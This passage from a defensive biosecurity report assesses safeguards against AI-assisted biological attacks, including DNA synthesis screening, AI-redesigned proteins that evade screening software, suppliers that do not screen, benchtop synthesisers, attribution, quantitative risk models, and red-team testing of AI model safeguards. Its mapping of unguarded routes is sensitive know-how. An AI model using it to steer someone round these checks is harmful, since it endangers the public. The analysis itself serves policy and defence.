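The sequence check depends on resemblance, but AI tools can design a protein that has a substantially different sequence from a known toxin and may still do the same job. According to MIT's student newspaper, The Tech (2025), Jacob Beal of RTX BBN Technologies discovered the problem in about 2023. He gave his team's screening software 10,000 AI-modified versions of a toxin, and it caught almost none of them.

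Beal then worked with Microsoft, DNA suppliers and other software makers on a larger study, which *Science* published in October 2025. The researchers used AI to redesign proteins of concern, such as toxins and viral proteins, and ran the sequences through four screening tools, along with harmless sequences to check for false alarms. Computer models predicted which redesigned proteins would fold like the originals and might therefore still work. Many of these proteins were hard for the original software to detect, so its makers updated it. Stewart writes in *AI and synthetic DNA could be a lethal combination* that the study suggested updated tools could catch most sequences disguised with current AI.

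The *Science* study didn't establish that the redesigned proteins worked, because a protein that folds correctly in a computer model may not work in a test tube. It also tested software rather than suppliers, so it can't show whether a customer check would have stopped an order that the software missed.

Later work reduced the uncertainty about both function and short pieces of DNA. Researchers made redesigned versions of harmless proteins in the laboratory. Summarising the results in *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools*, Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues (2026) write that the design tools may not yet be good enough to preserve a protein's function while changing its sequence enough to evade the updated software. This is reassuring, although toxins may not behave like the harmless proteins.

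Wittmann and colleagues then tested whether the software could recognise redesigned proteins from short pieces of the DNA that encodes them. They used 5,505 hazardous sequences, most of them redesigned, and 1,036 harmless ones. A US framework from 2024 calls for suppliers to detect pieces of 200 nucleotides (the units of DNA), and recommends that they be able to detect pieces of 50 by October 2026. Two of the four tools performed about as well on pieces of 50 as on whole sequences. Of the other two, one missed many hazards and the other flagged too many harmless sequences, but newer versions of both did better.

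The researchers scored each tool with the correlation coefficient φ from the earlier discussion of filters, which here measures how closely a tool's flags match the truth. A score of 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. At 50 nucleotides the tools scored between about 0.5 and 0.8. With this study's mix of sequences, a tool would score 0.5 if it correctly judged 81 per cent of the hazardous sequences and 81 per cent of the harmless ones, and 0.8 if it correctly judged 94 per cent of each. A supplier's choice of software therefore substantially affects how accurately it can screen sequences of this length.

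Two things weaken this evidence. The test used only redesigned sequences that at least three of the four tools had already detected when whole, so the results don't apply to proteins the tools had missed. Several of the researchers also work for companies that make or use the software.

All four tools flagged fewer pieces as resemblance to known hazards fell, though they began to fail at different points. Running an order through two tools might catch more, but both would probably miss a hazardous protein that resembled nothing in their databases. *Beyond sequence similarity* proposes software that would predict what a protein does, starting with toxins because they are the easiest case. Wittmann and colleagues say no such system is ready for use. For short pieces, they expect suppliers to need other evidence, including the customer's identity and other orders. As design tools improve, a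 portfolio will therefore depend more on the customer check, which is currently less consistent than sequence screening.

Redesign is mainly a concern for the skilled small group, which could make a protein and test whether it works. A lone novice would struggle to do either, and a state doesn't need to order from a supplier. The importance of redesign also depends on the scale of harm in the threat model. Baum and colleagues consider toxins far less important to international security than agents that could cause a pandemic.

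### Suppliers that do not screen

Screening software, however good, works only at suppliers that use it. According to a map that Zakaria and colleagues cite, only 69 of more than 700 known suppliers worldwide are publicly known to screen orders, though others may do so without advertising it. Coverage looks much better by volume, since Baum and colleagues report an estimate that IGSC members monitor 80 per cent of global DNA synthesis.

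Suppose screening covers 80 per cent of orders and misses 10 per cent of the malicious ones it checks. Then 28 per cent of malicious orders get through if attackers choose suppliers as ordinary customers do, and all of them get through if attackers deliberately choose a supplier that doesn't screen. The arithmetic is the same as for the hosted and open-weight models in the opening section. A lone novice may choose as an ordinary customer would, but a designer should expect a skilled group to look for a supplier that doesn't screen.

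Extending basic checks to more suppliers can reduce risk more than improving checks that are already good. As before, cutting the existing screeners' miss rate from 10 to 1 per cent lowers the overall miss rate only from 28 to 20.8 per cent. If the remaining suppliers instead adopt a crude check that misses 30 per cent, the overall rate falls to 14 per cent, and an attacker who seeks out the weakest supplier succeeds 30 per cent of the time instead of always. Zakaria and colleagues similarly want suppliers to begin with simple sequence checks, identity checks and records, and worry that demanding the most advanced methods at once would deter newcomers.

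Cost is only one obstacle to screening. Baum and colleagues estimate that most suppliers could run the screening system SecureDNA on a single $2,000 desktop computer. But suppliers that skip screening can offer lower prices and faster delivery, and may attract customers whom others would question. In many countries, screening has received little attention. Researchers interviewed in 15 African countries reported little or no screening by the suppliers they used, largely because few of those countries have clear rules. A supplier that screens when others don't may also have nobody to tell about a suspicious order. Several governments are moving towards making screening compulsory, which would address price competition within their own borders.

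### Benchtop synthesisers

Because a benchtop synthesiser replaces the supplier, any screening has to happen when someone buys the machine, each time someone uses it, or both.

Baum and colleagues report that most of these machines don't screen. An owner can tamper with screening software on the machine, and existing online screening doesn't keep the user's research private. They propose a machine that physically can't start until an encrypted online check returns a valid result. A $50 computer could run the software, so the difficult part is making the lock hard to remove. Stewart also expects tamper-proof screening to be difficult to maintain.

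Checks on buyers are easier to introduce. AIChE's *AI-Designed Proteins Expose Gaps in Biosecurity* (2025) reports that the US encourages equipment makers to screen their customers much as DNA suppliers do. War on the Rocks suggests export controls on the machines if countries fail to introduce screening and prevent diversion. However, a check at the time of sale does not cover later users or prevent the buyer from reselling the machine.

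For now, making DNA in-house costs more and is more complicated than ordering it, which hinders a lone novice more than a funded group. If DNA synthesizers become cheap and easy to use, they could undo much of the benefit of screening at suppliers, so a portfolio designer should track their sales and capabilities and treat them as a separate route to obtaining DNA.

### Design records that a supplier could check

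A DNA supplier that receives an unfamiliar sequence usually can't tell how or why the customer designed it. The developer of the design tool may know more, but has no established way to pass the information on. NTI's *Developing Guardrails for AI Biodesign Tools* (2024) suggested attaching signed information about the design process and sharing it with suppliers. Berke, Kilian and colleagues (2026) developed this idea into a detailed proposal for RAND in *Verifiable Audit Trails for AI-Enabled Biological Design Tools*.

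The system would record the steps of a design in a common format, even when the user moved between tools. It relies on three established techniques:

- Hash chaining: software computes a short fingerprint, or hash, of each record and includes it in the next. If anyone later edits a record, its fingerprint no longer matches.
- Hardware-bound signing: a secret key held in a computer's hardware signs the records, which ties them to a particular machine.
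- An append-only log: users can add entries to the log but can't remove or replace earlier ones without detection.

A supplier could then check that a record was intact and belonged to the sequence in the order. A record showing months of work on a vaccine would support a customer's explanation, while a missing or inconsistent one would give the supplier reason to ask questions.

An intact record doesn't prove good intentions. Someone could document a plausible cover project, and someone running an altered open-weight tool could avoid making a record. A missing record is suspicious only when most honest customers supply one. Suppose one flagged order in 1,000 is malicious and attackers never attach a record. If 10 per cent of honest customers attach one, an order without a record has a 1.1 in 1,000 chance of being malicious, hardly more than before. If 95 per cent of honest customers attach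 one, the chance is about 20 in 1,000.

Berke and colleagues consider the technology mature and other obstacles more serious. No organisation exists to govern the shared infrastructure. The burden would fall unevenly on researchers, presumably harder on small laboratories than on large companies. Institutions also have limited capacity to review the records and act on them. Berke and colleagues therefore recommend designing the governance before spending more on the technology, while groups of suppliers run voluntary trials.

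They are right about the order, because if suppliers have nobody to read the records, the system will collect sensitive research data without stopping anyone. A less ambitious version might be enough for the riskiest tools. Baum and colleagues suggest that developers could host these tools and log the controlled designs that users produce, so that screening software could recognise those designs in later orders. This would work only for tools whose developers still control access, which excludes the many tools that are already open.

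### Detecting an outbreak and limiting the harm

Disease surveillance looks for signs of an outbreak in places such as clinics, laboratories and wastewater. It is valuable because it lets authorities act while there are fewer cases. If cases double every four days and nothing slows them, one case becomes about 130 after 28 days and about 1,000 after 40, so authorities who act 12 days sooner face an outbreak one eighth the size. Toxins don't spread from person to person, so after an attack with one, early detection would mainly help doctors treat people who had already been exposed.

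AI could help or hinder surveillance. *Protein design, generative AI and biological security* describes designed proteins that could capture an agent from a sample and make it easier to detect, but also warns that AI could help create variants that escape current diagnostic tests. If a diagnostic test and a supplier's screening software both check for resemblance to the same known agents, an unfamiliar agent might pass both. A portfolio that relies on sequence screening therefore gains more from surveillance that can detect an unexplained cluster of illness before anyone has identified the cause.

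Rapid medical response includes diagnosing patients, isolating cases, distributing protective equipment, and producing treatments and vaccines. Designed proteins might help too, since researchers have already developed some that bind to the influenza virus or the virus that causes COVID-19. But surveillance achieves little if nobody responds to the warning, and a vaccine that arrives after a fast pandemic has peaked saves far fewer lives.

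The strongest argument for response measures is that they reduce harm whoever the attacker is. Suppose that novices, skilled groups and states each account for a third of the expected harm, and that synthesis screening stops half of the novices' attacks, a quarter of the groups' and none of the states'. Screening alone then leaves 75 per cent of the harm. A medical response that cuts deaths by 40 per cent in every outbreak leaves 60 per cent, even though it is less effective than screening against novices. The two together leave 45 per cent. These numbers are invented, and a real response would do worse against an agent chosen to resist existing drugs or vaccines. States and skilled groups are the most likely to be able to find or design such an agent.

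Response measures also protect people from natural pandemics. War on the Rocks emphasizes preparing for known viruses, which is persuasive when the attacker is a novice, who would use a known agent. It is less persuasive for novel agents, against which general measures such as isolation and protective equipment are more dependable than stockpiled vaccines.

### Attribution and deterrence

Attribution means working out who carried out an attack. Investigators can combine the agent's genetic sequence with laboratory records, intelligence and ordinary police work. Records of DNA orders could help considerably. Baum and colleagues propose storing encrypted records of all orders, with the old keys divided among trusted authorities who would release them only after a catastrophe. Investigators could then search past orders for the agent's sequence, and customers' research would stay private in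 normal times.

A match would show who ordered the DNA, though not necessarily who released the agent. An attacker who used a natural sample, an uncooperative supplier or an unmonitored benchtop machine would leave no record to find. Attribution therefore depends on much the same coverage as synthesis screening and is weakest against the same people that screening is weakest against.

Surveillance, attribution and response might also discourage attacks. Good response measures make an attack less likely to achieve its aim, and good attribution makes punishment more likely. Deterrence is appealing because it could work on actors whom access controls can't stop. For example, a state that can make its own DNA still can't prevent other countries from investigating an outbreak or preparing for one.

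The evidence for deterrence is weak. Batalis says only that these measures may deter, and Baum and colleagues say that order records could. Zakaria and colleagues state that deterrence grows disproportionately as more suppliers screen, but they don't measure the effect and acknowledge that nobody has validated their wider framework in practice. Better evidence would be hard to get because people who abandon an attack seldom announce it, and attacks are too rare for us to learn much by comparing countries with strong and weak attribution.

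The historical evidence is also ambiguous. Fear of being caught didn't stop the Japanese group Aum Shinrikyo, which tried repeatedly in the 1990s to use botulinum and anthrax, according to CSIS. It had fewer than two dozen technical members and a budget in the millions of dollars, so it closely fits the skilled small group. But we can't tell from one case how many other groups held back. States have mostly refrained from large biological attacks, but CNAS says this is because the weapons are unwieldy and imprecise, so fear of attribution can't be the whole explanation.

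Deterrence probably works best on actors with something to lose. A government has territory, trade and armed forces that others could target, but only if they can identify it as the attacker with enough confidence to act. An apocalyptic group may welcome a disaster, and a lone attacker may expect to die. Deterrence also requires potential attackers to know about the safeguards and believe they work, which conflicts with keeping detection methods secret.

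A designer should set the deterrent effect to zero in the main estimate, then test how the result changes if deterrence prevents 10 or 30 per cent of attempts. For example, if a response measure halves the harm, the remaining risk is 50 per cent of the original without deterrence and 35 per cent if the measure also prevents 30 per cent of attempts. The measure may well be worth buying at 50 per cent, but if it is worth its cost only at 35 per cent, the case for it depends on a deterrent effect that nobody has measured.

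### Which actor each safeguard hinders

Few of these ratings are based on direct measurement. The ratings in the rows for surveillance and medical response show how much the safeguard could reduce harm after an attack by each actor.

| Safeguard | Lone novice | Skilled small group | State programme | What it needs from other safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence check | Strong for whole orders at suppliers that screen | Moderate, and weak if the group finds a supplier that doesn't screen | Negligible | Customer checks, wide coverage and records across suppliers |
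| Customer check | Moderate, since performance varies widely | Weak to moderate, and weak against an insider | Negligible | Sequence checks to show which orders need scrutiny |
| Controls on benchtop synthesisers | Moderate, helped by the cost of the machines | Moderate if the machine itself screens, otherwise weak | Negligible | Tamper-resistant hardware and an up-to-date list of hazards |
| Signed design records | Weak now, moderate if most honest customers use them | Weak | Negligible | Participating tools and suppliers, and staff to review the records |
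| Disease surveillance | Moderate to strong for agents that spread | Moderate to strong, less for unfamiliar agents | Moderate | A response that can start quickly |
| Rapid medical response | Strong for known agents with existing treatments | Moderate, less for modified agents | Moderate, less for novel agents | Early warning from surveillance |
| Attribution | Weak as a deterrent, useful for preventing a repeat attack | Uncertain | Potentially moderate, but unproven | Order records, intelligence and a credible threat of consequences |

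## Testing the set for weak points under each threat model

The tables in the previous two sections rate safeguards one at a time, in words such as "moderate" and "weak". An assessor can't add those words up. To find out what the safeguards achieve together, the assessor can take one threat model at a time and work through six steps:

1. Draw the routes the actor could take at each stage.
2. Mark the safeguards on each route.
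3. Look for routes with no safeguard, and for safeguards that depend on the same data, people or method.
4. Estimate how much gets through, as a range.
5. Let the actor change routes in response to the safeguards, and estimate again.
6. Run an exercise with the real organisations, using harmless stand-ins for an attack.

The first three steps need no numbers. An assessor short of time should still do them, because an unguarded route usually matters more than a small error in a pass rate.

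### Mapping the routes

*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) describes the path to a biological weapon as a hazard (a capable AI model), an event (the release of an agent) and a consequence (mass injury and death), and maps the steps between them in a flowchart. This helps an assessor see where to intervene. A test of a portfolio also needs a branch for each alternative route. The table lists some of these routes for the skilled small group.

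| Stage | Route | Safeguards on it |
|---|---|---|
| Information | Hosted model | Refusals, classifiers, account monitoring |
| Information | Open-weight model or biological tool | Few or none |
| Information | The group's own expertise | None |
| Materials | Supplier that screens | Sequence and customer checks |
| Materials | Supplier that doesn't screen | None |
| Materials | Benchtop synthesiser | Sometimes a check on the buyer |
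| After release | All routes | Surveillance, medical response, attribution |

A group that relies on its own expertise and a supplier that doesn't screen would meet no safeguard in this table until after the release. The table for a lone novice would omit the row on expertise, while the table for a state would include a row for the state's own laboratories, which make most of the other rows optional.

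Some gaps aren't worth trying to close. For example, no safeguard can restrict what the group's members already know, so the assessor should record that route as open and examine the later stages more closely.

To find shared dependencies, the assessor lists what each safeguard needs, such as a database of hazards, proof of identity, stored records or a team of reviewers. They then cross out one item at a time and note which safeguards would be weakened or disabled. For example, losing reliable proof of identity would weaken both managed access to AI models and customer checks at DNA suppliers.

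Testers shouldn't look for one decisive barrier. Many of the biology and biosecurity experts interviewed for *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025), a GovAI report, said that no single technical step would block every attempt today, and that removing any one step would not make every attempt succeed.

### An example with five safeguards

Every number in this example is invented. The table gives the remaining risk from each actor, where 1 means the safeguard makes no difference.

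| Safeguard | Lone novice | Skilled small group | State programme |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: safeguards on hosted models | 0.7 | 0.9 | 1 |
| B: safeguards on open-weight models and biological tools, without A | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| A and B together | 0.3 | 0.8 | 1 |
| C: synthesis screening | 0.4 | 0.7 | 1 |
| D: shared warning signs, unless A and C are both present | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| D: further factor when A and C are both present | 0.8 | 0.5 | 1 |
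| E: attribution and response | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.6 |

All other combinations multiply. A and C together, for instance, leave 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.28 of the risk from the novice.

B alone doesn't reduce the risk, because a novice who can't get help from an open-weight model asks a hosted one instead, and the hosted models have no safeguards without A. A alone reduces the risk somewhat, because some novices give up when a hosted model refuses, though others switch to an open-weight model. With A and B both in place, the novice loses both routes and the remaining risk falls to 0.3, whereas multiplying the separate figures would have given 0.7.

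Under D, AI companies and DNA suppliers tell one another about suspicious users. This depends on both A and C, because without A the AI companies have nothing to report, and without C the suppliers aren't checking orders, so nobody acts on a warning. When both are present, D halves the risk from the skilled group, whose requests and orders may each look reasonable until someone sees them together. It reduces the risk from the novice by less, because the novice is more likely to make a mistake that one organisation can spot alone.

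An assessor who tested each safeguard by adding it to an empty portfolio would reject B and D. The opposite test starts with the full set and removes one safeguard at a time.

| Portfolio | Lone novice | Skilled small group | State programme |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five | 0.09 | 0.22 | 0.6 |
| Without A | 0.36 | 0.56 | 0.6 |
| Without B | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.6 |
| Without C | 0.27 | 0.64 | 0.6 |
| Without D | 0.11 | 0.45 | 0.6 |
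| Without E | 0.10 | 0.28 | 1 |

Removing B more than doubles the remaining risk from the novice, and removing D doubles the remaining risk from the group. B and D both stop working without A, so removing A from the full set raises the group's risk from 0.22 to 0.56, even though A alone reduces it by only a tenth. Only one safeguard in the portfolio works against the state, and an assessor who just counted safeguards would miss this.

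### Estimates built from parts

Real inputs are much harder to obtain. One approach is to divide the risk into quantities that people can estimate separately. Righetti's model uses six of these quantities, and the right-hand column of the table below adds the safeguards that would change each one.

| Quantity | Righetti's estimate without advanced AI help | Safeguards that would change it |
|---|---|---|
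| Number of people | 150,000 with doctorates in laboratory biology, 20 million with science or technology degrees, 200 million others | None |
| Share able to make a virus in a laboratory | 20%, 1% and 0.1% of those groups | A and B |
| Share who get past other obstacles | About 67% of the first group and 26–33% of the others | C and D |
| Attempts per million capable people per year | 0.3, 0.03 and 0.01 | Deterrence |
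| Chance that a release becomes an epidemic | 20% | Detection and response |
| Deaths if it does | 2.5 million | Medical response |

The third row of the model is worth checking before reuse. Righetti labels it as the share "caught or stopped", but the totals for biologists and for the general public fit much better if it is the share who get through.

The model covers individuals and groups of up to five people who act without direction from a state or terrorist organisation. It therefore includes lone novices and the smallest skilled groups, but not an organisation like Aum Shinrikyo. Righetti estimates that these people have a 0.15 per cent chance each year of causing an epidemic that kills more than 10,000, which works out at 2,000 expected deaths a year.

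Righetti then considers AI that enables an extra 10 per cent of science graduates to synthesise an influenza virus and also helps them write satisfactory attack plans. Without new safeguards, the annual chance rises to about 1 per cent and the expected deaths to 14,000. The number of capable people rises elevenfold, from 89,000 to 981,000, but the risk rises only about sevenfold, partly because most of the newly capable people belong to groups Righetti considers less likely to try.

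Righetti's estimate of expected deaths in the AI scenario is very uncertain, with a 90 per cent range of 1,200 to 305,000. Six subject experts and five superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions) reviewed the model and gave their own estimates. Their median was 8,000 deaths, with a range almost as wide.

The number of people who would try is probably the least certain quantity. Public records suggest about 0.3 incidents a year in the United States involving the toxin ricin, but some specialists told Righetti that more than ten people a year intend to use it. An assessor can often do without this number. If a safeguard doesn't affect how many people try, the number cancels out when the assessor calculates the fraction of the risk that remains with the safeguard in place. The assessor needs it only to compare threat models or to decide how much to spend on the whole problem.

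SaferAI has developed a more elaborate method. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) divides each scenario into the number of attackers, the number of attempts each makes per year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage it does. Experts estimate each quantity first without AI, then with models that reach particular scores on capability tests.

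SaferAI represents each scenario as a Bayesian network, a diagram in which the probabilities for one quantity can depend on the values of others. In biology, such a network could let the chance of passing a supplier's check depend on whether the actor had AI help, a link that multiplying fixed estimates would leave out.

The experts give a most likely value and a range for each quantity, discuss their disagreements and then estimate again. A Monte Carlo simulation draws values at random from these ranges many times, and the results form a range for the overall risk.

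SaferAI tested the method on cyberattacks in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025). Murray, Quarks and colleagues built nine scenarios and asked a panel of nine experts to estimate AI's effect in one of them. They also used language models as simulated experts. In seven of the nine scenarios, the estimated risk was higher with the AI of the time than without it. The human experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities. The simulated experts often gave lower estimates than the humans for those quantities and expressed more certainty. Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers yet.

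SaferAI intends the procedure for biological weapons too, and nothing in it is specific to computers. An assessor could reuse the panel, the ranges and the network almost unchanged, but would have much less data. Cyberattacks happen constantly, whereas 50 years without a deliberate epidemic would rule out only annual rates above about 6 per cent, even assuming a constant rate. Both of Righetti's scenarios are compatible with such a record. The cyber scenarios also use a public catalogue of attack techniques. An equally detailed biological catalogue would be dangerous to publish, so fewer outsiders could check the work.

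### Forecasts of the whole risk

Another approach is to ask people how likely a catastrophe is, with and without particular safeguards. Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters. The median expert put the annual chance of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people at 0.3 per cent, rising to 1.5 per cent if language models could match a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting.

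The study also tested a combination of safeguards, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* summarises the results. If AI enabled half of non-experts to synthesise influenza, the median expert expected an annual risk of 1.25 per cent. With safeguards on both AI models and DNA orders, the estimate fell to 0.4 per cent. By these estimates, the combination would remove about nine-tenths of the increase from AI and leave 32 per cent of the total risk.

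An assessor should check what the combination contained before using that figure. The experts assumed that the most advanced models would have to be closed, with no public release of their weights, and would resist prompts designed to bypass their safeguards. They also assumed that major economies would require DNA suppliers to screen customers and orders. In the example's terms, this is A, C and a very strong form of B. The figure is of little use for judging a portfolio in which capable open-weight models remain available, and an assessor can't work out from it how much each part contributes.

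Most participants predicted that AI wouldn't match the virologists until after 2030, but the Forecasting Research Institute and SecureBio found that OpenAI's o3 model had already done so by April 2025. Given that result, the experts' answers, taken literally, implied an annual risk of about 1.5 per cent.

A later survey didn't support that. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues questioned 77 superforecasters, biosecurity experts and virologists after o3 had passed the test, and their median estimate of the annual risk was still 0.3 per cent. The comparison is imperfect because the participants were different and the question also counted outbreaks that caused $1 trillion in damage. Even so, people may overestimate how much a hypothetical test result would change their minds. The participants also disagreed widely, with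 the middle half of their estimates running from 0.005 to 1 per cent.

Parry and colleagues also asked participants to predict the results of the laboratory trial with novices described earlier. The median forecast was that 12 per cent would complete the core tasks with only the internet and 27 per cent with AI. The actual figures were 6.6 and 5.2 per cent. Virologists were furthest off, with median forecasts of 30 and 40 per cent, and the superforecasters were closest, with 8 and 16 per cent.

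The forecasts were clearly too high, but the trial doesn't settle whether they were wrong about AI's relative effect. They implied that AI would multiply the success rate by about 2.3, which is within the trial's wide confidence interval. After seeing the results, 26 of the 65 people who answered a follow-up survey lowered their estimate of the risk, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median estimate fell from 0.3 to 0.2 per cent. For a hypothetical repeat of the trial in which AI raised the success rate from 5 to 25 per cent, the median forecast of the risk was 0.7 per cent.

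Righetti's 0.15 per cent and the panels' 0.3 per cent do not independently confirm each other, because Righetti worked on the first forecasting study and used survey data from the same institute to build the model. The estimates also cover different events, because the panels' figures are not limited to lone attackers, and the later survey explicitly included accidents. An assessor should treat them as little more than one piece of evidence.

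### Checking the example's inputs

Safeguards on AI can remove only the risk that AI adds, so an assessor can use estimates of uplift to check whether an input is possible. For A and B together to leave only 0.3 of the risk from the novice, AI must have multiplied that risk by at least 3.3 (1 ÷ 0.3). That factor is above the laboratory trial's whole interval for models from mid-2025, though it is possible in Righetti's scenario of more capable AI.

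If AI instead multiplied the risk by 1.4, the trial's central estimate for a typical task, A and B together could not reduce the remaining risk below about 0.71. A alone would reach that limit, so B would add nothing. The full portfolio would leave about 0.21 of the risk from the novice, compared with 0.09 in the example. The case for B therefore depends on how much AI helps novices, including how many it encourages to try.

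An assessor can decide which input to investigate first by varying each one across its plausible range and comparing how much the remaining risk changes. Suppose the assessor thinks D's factor for the skilled group could be between 0.3 and 1, and C's between 0.5 and 0.95. Varying D's factor alone moves the remaining risk for the full set between 0.13 and 0.45, while varying C's alone moves it between 0.16 and 0.30. A study of whether companies act on one another's warnings would therefore reduce the uncertainty more than another test of screening software.

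### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) outlines two kinds for misuse. In an "inability" case, the developer uses capability tests to argue that the model can't provide dangerous help. In a "red teamed" case, the developer accepts that the model is capable of this but argues that the safeguards are sufficient because skilled testers found them hard enough to get past.

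An inability case is simpler because it doesn't depend on any safeguard working, but a developer can no longer make one if its model has probably crossed a threshold such as CB-1. In a red-teamed case, testers can measure how difficult it is to reach a dangerous capability, but Shah and colleagues acknowledge that more research is needed to relate that difficulty to overall risk. Such a case provides good evidence for A but almost none about what happens when a refused user goes elsewhere.

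An assessor can use the format for the whole portfolio. The main claim might be that the remaining risk from the skilled group is below 0.3. Supporting claims would include that screening covers the suppliers the group could use and that warnings reach someone who can stop an order. Writing the claims down makes it obvious which ones lack evidence.

The format also shows how small doubts about each claim add up. Murray and colleagues point out that high confidence in a main claim requires extremely high confidence in every claim that supports it. If a case depends on ten independent claims and the assessor is 95 per cent sure of each, the chance that all ten are true is only about 60 per cent.

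Each of the four methods is most useful for a different part of the test. Assessors can divide the risk into parts to identify what to estimate, and an expert panel can supply the values. Comparing the result with forecasts of the total risk can reveal whether it is far from the forecasts, while a safety case records the assumptions that later tests should challenge.

### Attackers who adapt

All the calculations so far use fixed probabilities, a practice that critics of risk assessment have long objected to. After the attacks of 2001, the US Department of Homeland Security built a computer tool to rank the risks from 28 biological agents. Experts supplied the probability of each choice a terrorist might make. The National Research Council's *Department of Homeland Security Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (2008) recommended that the department stop using the tool until it had corrected the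 tool's deficiencies.

The committee objected mainly that terrorists, unlike earthquakes, observe defences and look for weaknesses. The National Research Council therefore argued that the probability of an attacker choosing a particular course should be "an output of analysis, not an input". If an expert estimates that 80 per cent of attackers will use a hosted model, the next safeguard may change that share.

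*How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts* (Brown and Cox, 2011) shows that a ranking of attacks by likelihood can become wrong once the attacker learns it. Suppose experts rank five possible attacks. An attacker who knows the ranking avoids the top two because the defender may be ready for them, and the bottom two because they probably won't work. He chooses the third, so the two attacks that the experts considered most likely now have no chance of happening.

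Secrecy doesn't solve the problem. In another of their invented examples, an attacker can strike one of two ports, with a 30 per cent chance of success at the north port and a 60 per cent chance at the south port. A successful attack on an undefended port would kill a million people. The defender can either cut that number to 100,000 at one port or cut it to 200,000 at each.

If the attacker knows only these odds, he chooses the south port. Concentrating the defences there saves 540,000 lives on average (0.6 × 900,000), compared with 480,000 if the defender splits them. But if the attacker can find out in advance whether the southern attack would work, there is a 40 per cent chance that he learns it wouldn't and turns north. Concentrating on the south still saves 540,000 lives on average, but splitting the defences now saves 576,000, because it also protects people when he switches. The best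 defence therefore depends on what the attacker can learn, even though he never sees the defender's analysis.

Brown and Cox also show why an assessor shouldn't pool data on different kinds of attacker. In their hypothetical data, elite attackers succeed 50 per cent of the time with one type of attack and 91 per cent with another, while ordinary attackers succeed 5 and 10 per cent of the time. The pooled success rates are 46 per cent for the first type and only 11 per cent for the second, because elite attackers made nearly all the attempts of the first type and hardly any of the second. A defender who treated the first type as the weak point and pushed attackers towards the second would roughly double each group's success rate. A pass rate for a chatbot or a DNA supplier can mislead in the same way if it mostly reflects who happened to try.

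Analysts can use game theory, which treats each side's choice as a response to the other's. In one of the models the National Research Council suggested, the defender first decides what to build. The attacker sees the visible defences and chooses the most promising attack. The defender then responds with the resources that the first decision made available. The analyst looks for the investment that leaves the least harm when the attacker chooses the best attack.

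Standard game theory assumes that each side knows the other's options and aims, and that both know this. But a lone novice is unlikely to have studied the whole defensive system. *An Adversarial-Risk-Analysis Approach to Counterterrorist Online Surveillance* describes a method, adversarial risk analysis, that drops this assumption. The analyst models the attacker's decision, including uncertainty about what the attacker knows and wants, and calculates how likely the attacker is to choose each option.

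Brown and Cox recommend another approach, robust optimisation. The assessor sets out the range of probabilities that could be true, given what the attacker might know, and chooses the defence whose worst result in that range is least bad. This protects against well-informed attackers, but a very wide range can lead a defender to spend heavily on defending against an attacker who doesn't exist.

Estimates are still useful despite this objection. An assessor can measure the chance that screening software recognises a sequence, because it is a property of the software. The share of attackers who place an order where that software runs depends on their choices, so the assessor should model it separately for each actor.

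In the five-safeguard example, suppose C's figure for the skilled group came from a test in which nobody looked for another supplier. A group that finds a supplier that doesn't screen avoids C, and D stops working because no supplier is checking the order. The remaining risk rises from 0.22 to 0.64, the same as if nobody had built C. If half of such groups found that supplier, the average remaining risk would be 0.43. An assessor who doesn't know the share should report both 0.22 and 0.64 and explain that the difference comes from suppliers that don't screen.

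The department reported relative risks on a scale that hid the underlying numbers, and the committee objected that decision makers need some sense of absolute size. The same objection applies to the remaining risk of 0.22 in this example. That figure could mean 200 expected deaths a year or 20,000, so the assessor should report it with an estimate of the risk without safeguards, however wide the range.

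### Exercising the whole system

An exercise that includes the people who would have to act can reveal problems that calculations can't, such as a warning sent to an email address nobody reads. The National Research Council recommends exercises in which a red team plays the terrorists and tries to win, because this helps show how defenders would respond to each course of action.

Shah and colleagues describe how to test the safeguards on one AI model for weak points. Testers start with the developer's argument that the safeguards are sufficient, identify its key assumptions and try to disprove them. The developer gives the testers advantages, such as full knowledge of the safeguards or a weakened version to attack, because a real attacker might work much harder than they do. The testers should be separate from the people who built the safeguards, because the builders may overlook the same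 weaknesses again.

A test of the whole portfolio can follow the same principles, but its main targets are the connections between organisations. The organisers might place an agreed, harmless signal in an AI company's monitoring system and record whether a reviewer notices it, whether the warning reaches a DNA supplier, whether the supplier matches it to a customer and whether anyone holds the order. If each of these four steps works 90 per cent of the time, independently of the others, the whole chain works about 66 per cent of the time.

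That result would change the example, because D halves the risk from the skilled group only when the whole chain works. If it works 66 per cent of the time, D's average factor is about 0.67 instead of 0.5, and the remaining risk for the full set rises from 0.22 to 0.30. A few successful trials wouldn't prove that the chain is reliable, either. If 20 test signals all get through, the true failure rate could still be as high as 14 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence.

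The threat model should determine who plays the attacker. Results from testers with doctorates will overstate what a lone novice can do, so a test for the novice should use inexperienced people working on harmless tasks. A test for the skilled group should let the red team choose its own route, including one that avoids every participating organisation. If the organisers exclude such routes as out of scope, they will test the safeguards only on routes that already have them.

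## Choosing which safeguards to build

Governments and companies can't afford every safeguard that has been proposed. One RAND report from August 2026 contains nine strategies, which Axios describes as aimed at a range of actors. A designer therefore has to choose a set, and the best set for one threat model may be a poor one for another.

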